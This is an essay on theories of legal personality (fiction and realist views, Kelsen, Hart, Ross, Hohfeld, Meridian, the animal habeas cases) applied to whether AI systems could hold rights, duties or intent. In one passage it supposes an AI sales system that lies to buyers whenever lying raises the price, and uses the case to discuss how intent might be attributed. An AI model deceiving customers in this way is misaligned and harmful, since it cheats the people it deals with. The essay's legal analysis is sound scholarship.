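# Legal personality as a bundle of norms: Kelsen, Hohfeld, Hart and the legal status of AI

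## The dispute over what a legal person is, and Kelsen's answer

A legal person is anything the law treats as a holder of rights or duties. In modern legal systems, human beings, companies, towns, universities and states are all legal persons. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for centuries about what such different things have in common. They usually start with the company, because it can do many things in law that none of its members does.

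Suppose an incorporated club buys a plot of land. The club, not its members, owns the plot. If a neighbour damages the land, the club has to bring the lawsuit, and the compensation goes into the club's funds. If nobody pays the purchase price or the land tax, the seller or the tax office sues the club. The bailiff then takes the club's assets but, under the usual limited liability, not the members' savings.

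A company may even have powers that all its members lack. In *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926), the American philosopher John Dewey imagined married women, whom the common law had barred from making contracts, forming a corporation. A court might have refused to let them form it, but once it existed hardly anyone would have denied that it could contract. A corporation also lacks some powers that people have, such as the power to marry. The English legal historian F.W. Maitland, whom Dewey quotes, called the corporation a "right-and-duty-bearing unit" and pointed out that a great many legal statements about x and y are true whether the letters stand for men or for corporations.

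### Fiction, organism or definition

On the fiction theory, only human beings are really persons, and lawyers pretend that the club that owns the land is one. The German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny gave the theory its standard nineteenth-century form. He held that rights exist for the sake of each human being's freedom, so their natural holder is a human being, and the state artificially extends the capacity to hold them to other bodies. Dewey traces the idea back to Pope Innocent IV, who reigned from 1243 to 1254. Innocent reasoned that a cathedral chapter has neither body nor will, so it could not commit a wrong or be excommunicated. Its members had to be excommunicated individually.

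Otto von Gierke, a German historian of law, answered with the realist theory. He argued that an organised group is a living thing with a will of its own, and that legislators who grant it personality recognise something that already exists. On this view, a director who signs a contract is part of the company, roughly as a hand is part of a body. Maitland introduced the theory to English readers and evidently sympathised with it.

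The American John Chipman Gray and the New Zealander John Salmond, who both wrote widely read books on jurisprudence, defined a person more simply, as any subject of legal rights or duties. The definition requires neither a body nor a will. It became common enough to be called the orthodox view, but the legal theorist Visa Kurki rejects it because it would count slaves as persons, since they could commit crimes, and animals too, since welfare statutes protect them.

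Dewey similarly wrote that in law, "person" signifies what law makes it signify, much as "dry" means something different for wine than for solids. He thought lawyers went wrong by assuming that a thing must have certain inner properties before it can hold rights, and then borrowing the list of properties from theology, psychology or metaphysics. One of his examples was the French jurist Léon Michoud, who declared the notion of a person purely juridical but then immediately asked which beings are of such a nature that rights can belong to them.

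Dewey's other evidence was historical. Some writers treated trade unions as real persons in order to make them liable, and others treated groups as real persons in order to raise their standing against the state. Opponents denied that unions were persons in order to hamper collective bargaining, but the same denial also helped union funds escape liability. This is good evidence that neither theory determined how the cases were decided, though it does not prove either theory false. H.L.A. Hart later traced the problem further back, to the demand for any definition of "company".

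AI systems have reopened the question because they can now order goods, negotiate and carry out long tasks without a human choosing each step. A contract or an injury may therefore result from something no human decided. Anyone who asks whether such a system could "really" be a person faces the same choice between Savigny and Gierke. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen argued that both of them had started from a mistaken premise.

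### Kelsen: the person as a set of norms

Kelsen (1881–1973) wanted a theory of law free of moralising, political ideology, and attempts to turn legal scholarship into a natural or social science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law*, this is why he called his theory "pure". He set out his account of the person in *General Theory of Law and State* (1945) and again in the second edition of *Pure Theory of Law* (German 1960, English 1967, Spanish 1982 as *Teoría pura del derecho*).

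The account depends on what he meant by a duty. A norm lays down what ought to happen, and the typical legal norm provides for a coercive act, such as imprisonment or the seizure of goods, on some condition. In schematic form:

*If X fails to do A, an official ought to impose sanction S on Y.*

X owes the duty to do A, because X's conduct brings on or averts the sanction, and Y is liable to that sanction. Usually X and Y are the same human being, but Kelsen allowed for cases where they differ, and companies are one. A right, in his narrow technical sense, is the legal power to start the proceedings that end in the sanction.

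On this basis Kelsen separated "man" from "person". Human beings, he held, are a subject for biologists and physiologists. *The Person at Law from the Point of View of Pure Legal Science*, by the Czech legal theorist Karel Beran (2013), quotes the 1945 text: "Person is a concept of jurisprudence, of the analysis of legal norms". Kelsen observed that traditional lawyers partly concede the distinction when they say that slaves were human beings without legal personality. Legal norms apply only to particular acts and omissions, and the rest of what a human being does has no relation to the legal order.

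Lawyers say that a person "has" rights and duties, as if the person were something separate from them, and so they look for that separate thing. Kelsen compared this to saying that a tree has a trunk, branches, leaves and flowers. "Tree" is our word for the whole that these parts make up, and nobody thinks it names a further object. In the same way, the person who "has" certain rights and duties *is* those rights and duties, which we gather into a unity and talk about as though it were somebody. Beran reports that Kelsen saw the search for a separate bearer as a survival of animism, the belief that a soul sits inside every object and rules it.

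Kelsen thought the only real problem in the subject was what holds a bundle of rights and duties together as one person. Since he regarded rights and duties as themselves norms, this meant explaining what makes many norms into one set. For a human being, the norms belong together because they all concern the conduct of the same human being. For a company, they are united by its articles, the founding document that sets out who does what.

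It follows that the "natural" person is as much a legal construction as the company. Kelsen also gave a separate argument for this. Lawyers call both human beings and companies persons because both hold rights and duties. But the holder of a company's rights is not a human being, so being human cannot be what the two have in common as holders.

Savigny's followers could reject the first step of this argument. On the fiction theory, a company holds rights only by pretence, so "holder" means something different for a company than for a human being, and there is no common feature to look for. Kelsen's argument about the tree is therefore better, because it applies to human beings directly and needs no comparison with companies. The norms that govern a single human being mention acts, conditions and sanctions, and none of them depends on a bearer who exists before the norms and apart from them.

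Kelsen suspected that jurists clung to a bearer of rights that exists before the law because it protected private property. If the owner comes before the law, legislators may not abolish private property, however democratic they are. He found this motive in Hegel and in the jurist Georg Friedrich Puchta, who had defined the legal subject by its free will. Kelsen's own account removes this prior subject. Nobody can therefore exclude AI systems from personhood by pointing to biology, since "person" was never a biological term, or demand personhood for them by proving that they have a will.

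### Who acts when a company acts

In *General Theory of Law and State*, Kelsen divided the conduct that a norm regulates into a material element, what must be done, and a personal element, who must do it. A statute that taxes a human landowner specifies both. When the landowner is a club, according to *Pure Theory of Law*, the statute specifies only the material element, and the club's articles specify the personal one, for instance by providing for a treasurer, who then has to pay the tax. Kelsen therefore described the articles as a partial legal order within the legal order of the state.

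So the treasurer's conduct fulfils or breaches the duty. In the schema, X is the treasurer, while the sanction falls on other people through the club's assets. Lawyers attribute the treasurer's conduct to the club and say that the club paid or defaulted. Kelsen called this attribution a mental operation that is always possible but never necessary, because lawyers can describe the same situation without it.

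He illustrated how loose the practice is. The articles authorise the treasurer to pay the tax, but presumably not to evade it. A lawyer who attributes only authorised conduct to the club will conclude that it can owe tax but cannot commit a tax offence, while one who also attributes the breach to the club will call it an offender. The norms determine which assets the bailiff may seize, and they are the same under either description. On Kelsen's reading, Gierke's theory of the legal person as an organism results from taking this way of speaking literally, and scholars have worked on problems that exist only in the theory.

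### Norms for animals, things and AI systems

Kelsen was inconsistent about whether the X in the schema must be a human being. In the pages on companies he wrote that duties and rights can only have human conduct as their content, as though this followed from the concepts. Earlier in the same book he treated it as a fact about modern law, and recalled the command in Exodus to kill an ox that has killed a man, the special court in Athens that tried stones and swords, and medieval proceedings against bulls and swarms of locusts. He did not deny that these were law, and he reasoned that if a legal order directs sanctions against animals, the animals owe legal duties. He found the idea absurd by present standards and attributed it to animism. That explanation may be wrong, since medieval courts gave some accused animals careful due process, which may have had more to do with protecting the legal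 system than with souls. Whether or not he was right about animism, it still follows from his reasoning that modern norms regulate only human conduct because modern legislators direct sanctions only at human beings.

Animals and things still appear in modern norms in other roles. A statute that protects a rare species or a historic building places duties on people, and according to Kelsen, legislators pass it because they think the protection valuable to the human community. A non-human event can also be the condition of a norm, as when neighbours must help the victims of a flood. Officials may also use force when nobody has done wrong, for example to destroy diseased livestock, pull down a house that is about to collapse, or confine someone with a contagious illness. Kelsen did not count such force as a sanction in the strict sense.

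If an AI system orders supplies for a firm without human review, and one order breaks a legal prohibition, whose conduct did the prohibition regulate?

Legislators can treat the order as they treat the flood, as an event that requires some human being to act. They can require the owner to test the system beforehand, shut it down, or compensate the victim. Kelsen's theory easily accommodates these duties, but their content differs from that of the original rule. "Do not place such orders" has become "do not run a system carelessly" or "pay if it places one", and if the owner took every precaution, no human being has broken the original rule.

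Kelsen's analysis of companies does not close the gap. The state's norm determines what ought to be done and leaves the company's articles to determine who is to do it. If the articles, or a board acting under them, assign purchasing to software, no human being fills that role. An order can be traced back to the directors who chose to install the software, but nobody chose to place that order.

Legislators could instead aim the norm at the system itself, making its output the condition for deleting it or for seizing a fund set aside in its name. By Kelsen's reasoning about the ox, they would then have given the system a legal duty. This would be so even if a threat meant nothing to a machine, because Kelsen insisted in *General Theory of Law and State* that coercion matters to law as an act for which the norm provides, "not as a process in the mind of the individual subject to the norm".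 He required the legal order as a whole to be effective, but not each separate norm. A duty laid on an AI system is therefore conceivable in his terms, though it might be futile.

### The empty point

If legislators can attach norms to an ox or a piece of software, "person" may no longer mean anything. This worry arose within Kelsen's own school. František Weyr, the leading Czech follower of the pure theory, thought that Kelsen had kept too much of the human being when he defined the physical person through the conduct of one individual. In Beran's account, Weyr saw the person as like a point in geometry, a mere address to which norms direct duties. Legislators may place the point on anything in the world, or even on the idea of something that does not exist.

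Josef Slezák, another Czech member of the school, objected in 1947 that nearly everything fits the description of such a point. A state, a government agency and a grocer all do. The concept has no feature that distinguishes them, so it doesn't give a judge enough to apply the law.

The objection is stronger against Weyr than against Kelsen, who held that each set of norms is tied together by the conduct of one human being or by one set of articles. Kelsen also never used the concept of a person to distinguish between candidates for legal personality. He regarded it as an aid to exposition that legal scholars could do without, and left all the distinctions to the norms. Even so, his two ways of tying norms together give little help with a new kind of candidate such as an AI system. The system may run in thousands of copies at once, with no single body whose conduct the norms could all regulate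 and, unless somebody drafts one, no founding document that specifies which outputs belong together.

Slezák's own remedy was to replace the person with what he called a norm-making unit, meaning a set of norms that equips someone to create further norms, such as contracts or judgments. Beran lists the matters that these norms have to settle:

- which person receives the power;
- whose expressions count as that person's;
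- what form and procedure the act requires;
- how far the power extends.

For a trading company, the answers might be its registered name, the signatures of two directors, the formalities of a written contract, and the business it was founded to do. Nobody has written such rules for an oak, so the oak is not a unit, and the concept now distinguishes units from other things. Legislators could use the same list to draft rules for an AI system. The second item would be the hard one, because they would have to say which of the system's outputs bind it and which are merely text. Slezák would have objected to such a rule, because he held that only a human intellect can form the judgments that make norms concrete, so people must act for any point that does not coincide with a human being. Weyr, like Slezák, had removed the human being from the definition but still required one in practice. When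 he turned from pure concepts to the application of law, he said that only an individual who can become aware of a duty and comply with it can owe one, which excludes babies and the insane.

Dewey offers a better answer to the charge of emptiness, because he explains, without saying that trees lack some essence, why nobody bothers to make them legal persons. He proposed to define a legal subject by its consequences. Human beings and corporations act differently depending on the rights and duties they have, whereas trees and molecules, though they also affect society, would behave the same whether or not a court ascribed rights and duties to them. Whether a given thing's behavior depends on its rights and duties is then a question of fact.

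The test is too strict as it stands. A newborn heir behaves the same with or without the inheritance, and only the adults around the child behave differently. Dewey counted infants among the holders of rights, so he must have meant to include changes in how other people act. But then the test no longer excludes trees, because people would also act differently around a tree if a guardian could sue on its behalf. The test works well for duties, however. A thing passes if it acts differently because it has a duty, and engineers can check this for an AI system by running it with and without the rule.

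## Hart: explaining statements about companies instead of defining "company"

Kelsen's formula that a person is a set of norms fits badly into sentences lawyers use, such as "the club owes the seller of the plot £10,000", because a set of norms cannot owe anything. In his inaugural lecture at Oxford, *Definition and theory in jurisprudence*, Hart (1953) blamed such puzzles on the demand for a definition and proposed another kind of explanation.

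We can explain "dog" by pointing to dogs, but Hart observed that "right", "duty" and "corporation" lack this "straightforward connection with counterparts in the world of fact". Theorists who look for a counterpart anyway tend to give one of three answers, which Banaś (2025) quotes from Hart in *Ontology of Legal Personhood*: "corporation" is a collective name for complicated facts about ordinary people, the name of a fictitious person, or the name of a real person with a will and a life but no body. The last two are the fiction theory and the realist theory. The collective-name theory has trouble explaining the club's debt, because under limited liability none of the members owes it.

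Hart was reporting a common opinion when he wrote that this controversy was dead. His sentence, quoted at the start of *Fixing the misalignment of the concession of corporate legal personality*, begins "It is said by many that". Banaś, *Corporate Personality* (1991) and many others credit Hart himself with declaring the controversy dead. He wanted to learn from its structure, even if it was over.

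### From the word to the sentence

Hart took his method from Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer. The jurist William Blackstone had defined an estate as an interest, and Bentham replied that this was like trying to define a preposition by completing the sentence "a *through* is a ...". Bentham instead used a method he called paraphrasis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, this meant translating a whole sentence containing the difficult word into one that calls up images of things we can perceive.

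Hart still sought to explain whole sentences, but he did not insist on translating them. According to the obituary *H. L. A. Hart (1907-1992)*, he thought that a synonymous sentence is often impossible to find, and that it is then enough to specify the conditions under which the original is true. He also thought a definition would give lawyers the wrong kind of help, because definitions are instructions for using words, and people who puzzle over what a company is already use the word without difficulty.

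Hart's example was the cricket umpire's sentence "He is out". Nobody thinks that "out" names an object or a hidden quality of the batsman. The sentence is true when:

1. people are playing a game under the rules of cricket;
2. those rules provide that a batsman is out if any of several things happens, for instance if the ball hits the wicket or a fielder catches it;
3. one of those things has happened.

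The umpire draws a conclusion from the rules and the facts without stating them. Hart thought that an explanation of the umpire's statement should include its function of drawing a conclusion, as well as the conditions under which it is true.

"The club owes the seller £10,000" yields to the same treatment. It is true when:

1. a legal system is in force;
2. its rules provide that if an authorised officer signs a contract of sale in a registered company name, and the seller hands over the land, the price is payable from the funds held in that name;
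3. the treasurer, who had authority, signed such a contract for £10,000, the seller handed over the land, and nobody has paid.

In "He is out", the word "he" refers to a man, and only "out" has to be explained by giving the conditions under which the whole sentence is true. In the sentence about the debt, the subject has to be explained this way too, which makes the company case harder in this respect than the cricket case. The conditions above therefore mention a registered name, an officer and a fund, but no further thing called the club. Including "the club is liable" among them would have left the same puzzle unexplained.

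Followers of Savigny and of Gierke would check the same register, contract and bank account and agree that the debt exists. So neither theory is needed to make the sentence true, and a lawyer can accept the sentence without deciding whether the company is a fictitious person or a real one.

### Intention by analogy

Debts are an easy case. Many other rules are harder to apply to companies because they refer to what somebody intended or knew, and legislators and judges developed most of them with individuals in mind. English judges nevertheless held in the 1940s that a company could commit offences that required an intent to deceive.

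Hart described this as an extension by analogy. When lawyers say that a company intended to deceive, they rely on its likeness to a living person, and the meaning of "intend" shifts. Because the likeness is only an analogy, the judges had not discovered that companies have minds, and because the meaning had shifted, they were not pretending that companies do. Hart wanted them to ask under what types of conditions the law ascribes liabilities to corporations, instead of asking what a corporation is. They could then argue openly about how far the analogies already in the law justified a new extension. On this view, asking whether a company has a mind does not settle whether it can deceive.

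On Hart's approach, we answer "Can an AI system owe money?" by asking when "This system owes White £10" is true in a given legal system. If no rule ascribes debts to software, the sentence is false, whatever engineers might discover about the software. To make it true in some cases, legislators have to decide which outputs create a debt, which fund pays it and who answers White's claim in court.

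The question "Can an AI system intend?" leaves more to decide, because several kinds of fact could serve as the condition for intent. Legislators might choose the operator's instructions, a plan recorded in the system's logs, or the way the system's statements vary with what it stands to gain from them, and they might choose differently for different rules. Suppose a sales system tells buyers a falsehood only when doing so raises the price. The system closely resembles a lying salesman for the purpose of compensating a cheated buyer, but the resemblance is of little use for deciding prison sentences.

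### Ross's island

The Danish jurist Alf Ross reached a similar view in his essay "Tû-Tû" (1957). He imagined islanders who say that anyone who kills a totem animal, or meets his mother-in-law, is *tû-tû*, and that anyone who is *tû-tû* must undergo a purification ceremony. The islanders believe *tû-tû* is a dangerous infection. No such infection exists, but the rules still work because the word connects the forbidden acts with the ceremony. One could drop the word and say that whoever kills a totem animal must undergo the ceremony.

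Ross thought that "ownership" works in this way. The word is useful because it reduces the number of rules lawyers need. If there are *p* ways to become an owner and *n* legal consequences of being one, linking each way directly to each consequence takes *p × n* rules. Linking each way to "ownership", and "ownership" to each consequence, takes only *p + n*. With five ways and eight consequences, lawyers need thirteen rules instead of forty.

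"Legal person" saves labour in the same way, since a company formed by registration and a university founded by charter both acquire whatever consequences the law attaches to the term. This has a drawback for new kinds of entity. A single line in a statute declaring certain AI systems to be legal persons would bring them under every rule that already uses the term, including rules the drafters had never looked at.

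Ross went further than Hart and called *tû-tû* a word without meaning. The legal scholar A.W.B. Simpson objected in "The Analysis of Legal Concepts" (1964) that a word can have meaning even if the thing it names doesn't exist. For example, "great auk" still means something although great auks are extinct. Kelly, in *Legal Concepts, Logical Functions and Statements of Fact* (1968), tried to defend Ross by proposing that a word lacks reference when it makes no sense in sentences of the form "X is a ...", whether or not the thing exists. But Kelly also accepts that "Urk is *tû-tû*" can be true or false, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it makes no sense. Hart avoids this problem because, on his account, a word can help make a sentence true without naming anything.

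### Are "ball" and "wicket" any different?

Simpson also attacked the cricket example. Hart had contrasted "He is out", which draws a conclusion, with "The ball has hit the wicket", which states a fact. Simpson pointed out that the laws of cricket define "ball" and "wicket" too. Only an object of the right size, weight and material counts as a ball, so "The ball has hit the wicket" also draws a conclusion from rules.

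Kelly conceded that the truth of both "The ball has hit the wicket" and "He is out" depends on rules, but he relied on two differences between them. The first sentence describes an observable event, even though rules define its terms, whereas the second does not say what happened. And the events that make the first true all resemble one another, while a batsman may be out because the ball hit the wicket, because a fielder caught it, or because he was too slow between the wickets, events that only the rules group together. Kelly declined the easiest defence, that the rules attach consequences to being out and none directly to the ball's hitting the wicket, because someone could redraft the laws of cricket without the word "out".

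This answer is good enough for Hart's purpose, though it leaves a difference of degree. Kelly imagined a game in which the ball "hits the wicket" whenever the batsman punches the umpire. In that game, the phrase could be used to draw a conclusion. Another of his examples bears directly on companies. In the old rules on cattle trespass, "cattle" includes geese and turkeys, which is wider than its ordinary meaning, but the word still describes animals.

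Hart's remarks on analogy do not settle whether judges who extended "intend" to companies widened a descriptive word, as with "cattle", or turned it into a word like "out". If they widened it, a company that intends something must share some feature with a person who does. If they turned it into a word like "out", no shared feature is necessary, and the only question is whose state of mind counts under the rules.

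### Whose knowledge was the company's?

Lord Hoffmann, a British judge, took the latter view in the Privy Council's *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal to London from New Zealand. Meridian was a Hong Kong investment company. In 1990 its chief investment officer, Koo, and a senior portfolio manager, Ng, joined a scheme to take over Euro-National Corporation, a cash-rich New Zealand company, and pay for it with the company's own money. Until that money was available, they improperly used funds under Meridian's management to buy a 49 per cent holding for NZ$18.2 million. The scheme collapsed when Euro-National's independent directors put conditions on the use of its cash.

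Meridian was briefly a substantial holder of Euro-National's shares. New Zealand's Securities Amendment Act 1988 required such a holder to give notice once it knew that it was one. Meridian gave no notice, and its board and managing director knew nothing of the purchase. The question was whether Meridian itself had known that it was a substantial holder.

New Zealand's Court of Appeal held Meridian in breach because it regarded Koo as the company's "directing mind and will". Viscount Haldane had introduced that phrase in a 1915 shipping case, and it encourages people to look for the one human being who is the company's brain. Hoffmann also held Meridian in breach, but for a different reason. He said there is no company as such, "only the applicable rules". On his account, when lawyers say a company cannot do something, they mean that those rules would not count any human being's act as the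 company doing it.

Rules of attribution determine whose acts or knowledge count as the company's. Hoffmann began with the primary rules, which are found mainly in a company's constitution and in company law. They may provide, for instance, that a board's resolution is the company's decision. The general law of agency adds to them, and together these rules are usually enough. But a statute may require an act or state of mind of the person "himself", as most criminal statutes do. A court might then conclude that the statute does not apply to companies at all, which would be sensible if the only penalty were community service. Or it might apply the statute only to what the board or all the shareholders had approved. If that limit would defeat the statute's purpose, the court has to fashion a special rule of attribution by asking whose knowledge was meant to count as the company's, given the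 statute's language, content and policy.

The Act was meant to give the market prompt notice of who held large stakes. If only the board's knowledge counted, a company could delay disclosure by keeping its board uninformed. Hoffmann therefore counted the knowledge of the person who had acquired the shares with the company's authority. That person was Koo, whether or not he was the company's directing mind.

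Whose knowledge counts as the company's depends on the rule being applied. Walker (2015), in *Metaphor and Metaphysics in Company Law*, recalls a prosecution of the supermarket chain Tesco for selling an 18-rated video to a 14-year-old boy. Tesco had a defence if it neither knew nor had reason to believe that he was under age, and the court looked to what the till attendant knew, though no one would call her the mind and will of Tesco. On Hoffmann's account, Haldane's phrase had worked in 1915 because the company in that case apparently did nothing but own ships, so the person who ran the business also did what a human shipowner would do.

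Suppose an automated trading system, rather than Koo, buys the shares within its authority and records the size of the holding, and no human being looks at the record. The rules in *Meridian* attribute the acts and knowledge of natural persons, so on their existing terms there may be nobody whose knowledge counts. But Hoffmann's reason for choosing Koo applies equally here, since a company could otherwise avoid disclosure by leaving its purchases to software. Legislators could provide that a company knows what its trading system has recorded. This would also close the gap that Kelsen's analysis left when software places a prohibited order, because the order could count as the company's own act. The system would not need any rights or duties for that. It is less clear whether a court could do this by interpretation alone.

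### If some groups really are agents

The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that some groups have beliefs and aims of their own. In *Group Agency* (2011), he and Christian List treat an agent as anything that represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts on its representations to reach those goals. Their argument that groups can be agents rests on a problem about voting. Suppose the club's three committee members agree to buy a second plot if and only if the price is fair and the club can afford it.

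| Member | Is the price fair? | Can the club afford it? | Should the club buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. If the committee wants a position it can defend to the bank, it must either buy the plot against the wishes of two members or reject one of the two premises that most of them accept. Either way, the club's view on at least one question will differ from the majority's. Pettit concludes that a group which keeps its judgments consistent over time has attitudes that nobody can work out from its members' attitudes one question at a time.

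This is a serious argument against treating "the club thinks" as shorthand for "most members think". It gives less support to Gierke, since a consistent voting procedure is very different from a living organism. It also counts against the literal reading of Hoffmann's remark. Many companies have staff, procedures and settled policies as well as rules, and anyone predicting what a company will do may have to treat it as an agent.

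None of this makes Hart's account of the debt wrong, because being an agent is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a legal person. Walker describes shipping companies that own a single ship and operate with their parent company's money and on its directions. Such a company hardly has a view of its own, yet it owes its debts. A disciplined criminal gang may be an agent in Pettit's sense without being a legal person.

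Facts about agency can still be reasons for adopting one rule over another. If a company revises its procedures after being fined, that is a reason to fine it which doesn't apply to an empty shell. If a harmful decision resulted from a procedure like the one in the table, perhaps no individual deserves all the blame, which is a reason to hold the company liable as well. Legislators can also make such facts conditions of the rule itself. Australia's Criminal Code of 1995 allows a prosecutor to prove a company's fault by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Whether "the company intended it" is true then depends partly on how the company works.

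Banaś, following the legal theorist Ngaire Naffine, contrasts "Legalists", who think the law can confer personality on anything, with "Realists", who require some attribute such as reason or sentience. Hart's analysis supports the Legalists' view of what legislators can do. Realists can still argue about what legislators should do, but they must connect the attribute to a particular rule. For example, evidence that an AI system reliably keeps its agreements is relevant to whether it should be allowed to make contracts, but hardly relevant to whether it should be able to inherit a house.

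## Hohfeld: splitting legal status into separate relations

Whether an AI system should be allowed to make contracts involves several questions, including whether its orders would bind its owner or only a fund of its own, and whether it could sue a seller who fails to deliver. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), the American law professor Wesley Hohfeld supplied a vocabulary for separating these questions. He complained that lawyers tried to reduce every legal relation to "rights" and "duties", and that judges used "right" for four different things, sometimes switching between them in the middle of an argument.

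Hohfeld compared his terms to a lowest common denominator. Writing 1/3 and 2/5 as 5/15 and 6/15 makes them easy to compare. Similarly, his term "power" shows what an option to buy land, an agent's authority and a sheriff's sale of a debtor's goods have in common. These seemingly unrelated arrangements each consist mainly of one party's power to change another's legal position.

### Eight positions

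Hohfeld thought that formal definitions of such basic relations were unsatisfactory, if not useless. He arranged them in a scheme of correlatives and opposites and illustrated them from decided cases. According to *Hohfeld's Arc*, the formal definitions came from Arthur Corbin, an early defender of his work. With x and y as the parties and A as an act, one can state the four pairs like this:

- x has a claim against y that y do A exactly when y owes x a duty to do A.
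- x has a privilege against y to do A exactly when x owes y no duty to refrain from A. In that case y has a no-right that x refrain.
- x has a power over y exactly when x can change a certain legal position of y's by doing A. In that case y has a liability to the change.
- x has an immunity against y exactly when y cannot change a certain legal position of x's by doing A. In that case y has a disability.

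| If x has a(n) | then y has a | and x lacks the opposite, a | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim | duty | no-right | y has borrowed $100 from x and must repay it |
| privilege | no-right | duty | x walks across her own field, and y cannot demand that she keep off |
| power | liability | disability | y offers to sell x a car, and x can bind y by accepting |
| immunity | disability | liability | y tries to sell x's bicycle without permission, and x still owns it |

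A claim and its corresponding duty are the same legal relation, described from each party's side. Opposites concern only one party, who has either the claim or a no-right. The opposite of a privilege to do something is a duty *not* to do it. In Hohfeld's example, a landowner has promised a neighbour that he will walk onto his own land. With respect to the neighbour, he has both a privilege and a duty to enter, without contradiction.

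"Liability" is the term most likely to mislead, because it usually means a debt. Hohfeld thought that an innkeeper has no duty to serve a traveller until the traveller turns up and offers to pay, although legal writers said that innkeepers owed this duty to every member of the public. Before the offer, the innkeeper has only a liability, which the traveller has the power to turn into a duty. A liability can also be welcome. Kramer (2023), in *Hart on Legal Powers as Legal Competences*, gives the example of someone who is "liable" to receive gifts from a rich and generous cousin.

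Because the positions come in pairs, giving an AI system a claim means giving somebody else a duty. In a 1917 sequel, Hohfeld applied this point to a landowner's right to keep people off a field. He treated it as a separate claim against each other person, each with a matching duty, rather than a single right over a thing that holds against the whole world.

Newman (2017), in *Hohfeld and the Theory of in Rem Rights*, replies that Hohfeld failed to appreciate how useful the traditional category is. An example from the property theorist James Penner shows why. People walking through a car park can avoid damaging the cars without knowing who owns them. Similarly, if legislators let an AI system own a fund, everyone else would owe the system a duty not to take the money, but they already had to leave it alone when somebody else owned it. The change would matter mainly to people who deal with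 the owner, because it would affect who can spend the money and whose creditors can take it.

### One position without the others

Gray, whose definition of a person became the orthodox view, wrote that he had a right to eat shrimp salad he had paid for, even though it always gave him colic. Hohfeld found two things in this "right": a privilege to eat the salad, and a claim that other people not interfere. If the salad's owners tell X that he may eat it but that they don't promise to leave the dish alone, X wrongs nobody by eating it, but he has no complaint if one of them holds on to the dish. If X instead owns the salad and has promised Y never to eat it, he has lost his privilege as against Y but keeps his claim that Y not eat it.

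A person can also have a legal power without the privilege of exercising it. A landowner who has promised Y not to sell to Z breaks the promise by selling to Z, but the sale is still valid and Z gets the land. Similarly, if an owner merely instructs an AI purchasing system to place no order above $40,000, a larger order may still bind the owner. To prevent that, the law has to limit the power to place binding orders above that amount.

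Hohfeld found that judges missed these distinctions in important cases. In *Quinn v Leathem* (1901), union officials had pressed a butcher's customer to stop buying from him. Lord Lindley said the butcher was at liberty to deal with anyone willing to deal with him, called this liberty a right, and said that everyone had a correlative duty not to prevent its exercise. But a liberty to trade is a privilege, which implies only that other people have no claim that the butcher stop trading. Whether they must also refrain from interfering is, in Hohfeld's words, "ultimately a question of justice and policy".

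Hohfeld quotes a tax case in which this distinction mattered. One Tennessee company had received all the "rights, privileges, and immunities" of another, including its exemption from tax. The legislature left the word "immunities" out of the charter of a third company, the Phoenix. The United States Supreme Court treated the omission as significant and denied the Phoenix the exemption.

Corbin recounts in a later foreword to Hohfeld's *Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1919) that Hohfeld also applied the scheme to his own career. When Hohfeld moved from Stanford to Yale, his contract gave him a right to a permanent professorship and a privilege of returning to Stanford after a year. Stanford agreed to keep his old post open in the meantime, so both universities owed him a job and he had no duty to stay at either.

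### A chimpanzee and three elephants

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American advocacy group, has asked courts to free captive animals by habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging unlawful detention. In *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery* (2014), a New York appeal court refused the group's request on behalf of a chimpanzee called Tommy. Presiding Justice Karen Peters wrote that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or be held accountable for their actions, and that this made it inappropriate to give them rights such as the right to liberty.

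In Hohfeld's terms, Tommy has a claim that his keeper not confine him exactly when the keeper owes Tommy a duty not to confine him. Rights and duties are correlative in that Tommy's claim requires a duty on the keeper. This correlation does not require Tommy to owe any duties himself.

A misquotation may have contributed to the court's mistake. The court relied partly on *Black's Law Dictionary*, which quoted Salmond as defining a person as a being capable of rights *and* duties. Salmond had written "rights *or* duties", and the dictionary's editor agreed to correct the entry after the Nonhuman Rights Project found the error.

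Infants are a counterexample to the view that only those who bear duties can hold rights. A newborn has a claim that nobody injure it, but owes nobody anything. Judge Eugene Fahey of New York's highest court made this objection in a 2018 opinion in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*. He wrote that even if animals cannot bear duties, the same is true of infants and comatose adults, and no one thinks it improper to seek habeas corpus for a child.

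Peters had tried to meet the objection in a footnote. She wrote that some human beings are less able to bear duties than others, but that human beings collectively have the ability. This protects infants only by replacing the test of individual ability with one of species membership, which the newborn passes and the chimpanzee fails. New York's highest court relied on species more directly in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, a 2022 case about an elephant called Happy, reasoning that habeas corpus protects the liberty of humans because they are human.

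Peters also made a moral argument based on a social contract, under which people receive rights in return for accepting responsibilities. Hohfeld's logic cannot refute this, since he treated who should have which claims as a question of policy. But if the contract is with each individual, it excludes infants. If it is with humanity as a whole, Peters still has to explain why membership of a species should entitle someone to the contract's benefits.

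The Connecticut case *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. R.W. Commerford and Sons, Inc* (2019) concerned three elephants, Beulah, Minnie and Karen. Simpson (2019) reports in *Connecticut Appellate Court Denies Habeas Relief for Elephants* that the lower court dismissed the petition because the Nonhuman Rights Project lacked standing, the legal ability to bring the case, and alternatively because the petition was "wholly frivolous". The appeal judges agreed that the group lacked standing. They reasoned that elephants cannot bring such a case because they cannot bear duties, and that nobody can bring one for them as a "next friend" if they cannot bring it themselves. The group's *Petition for Certification* (2019) challenged the requirement that the elephant have standing first.

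Standing is a power, since whoever has it can start proceedings that may end in an order against the defendant. Liberty from confinement is a claim. The claim and the power often belong to different people. For example, a baby has the claim, and an adult exercises the power to sue on its behalf. So the Connecticut judges had to decide whether the elephants had a claim to liberty and who, if anyone, had the power to enforce it. The elephants' inability to bear duties does not settle either question.

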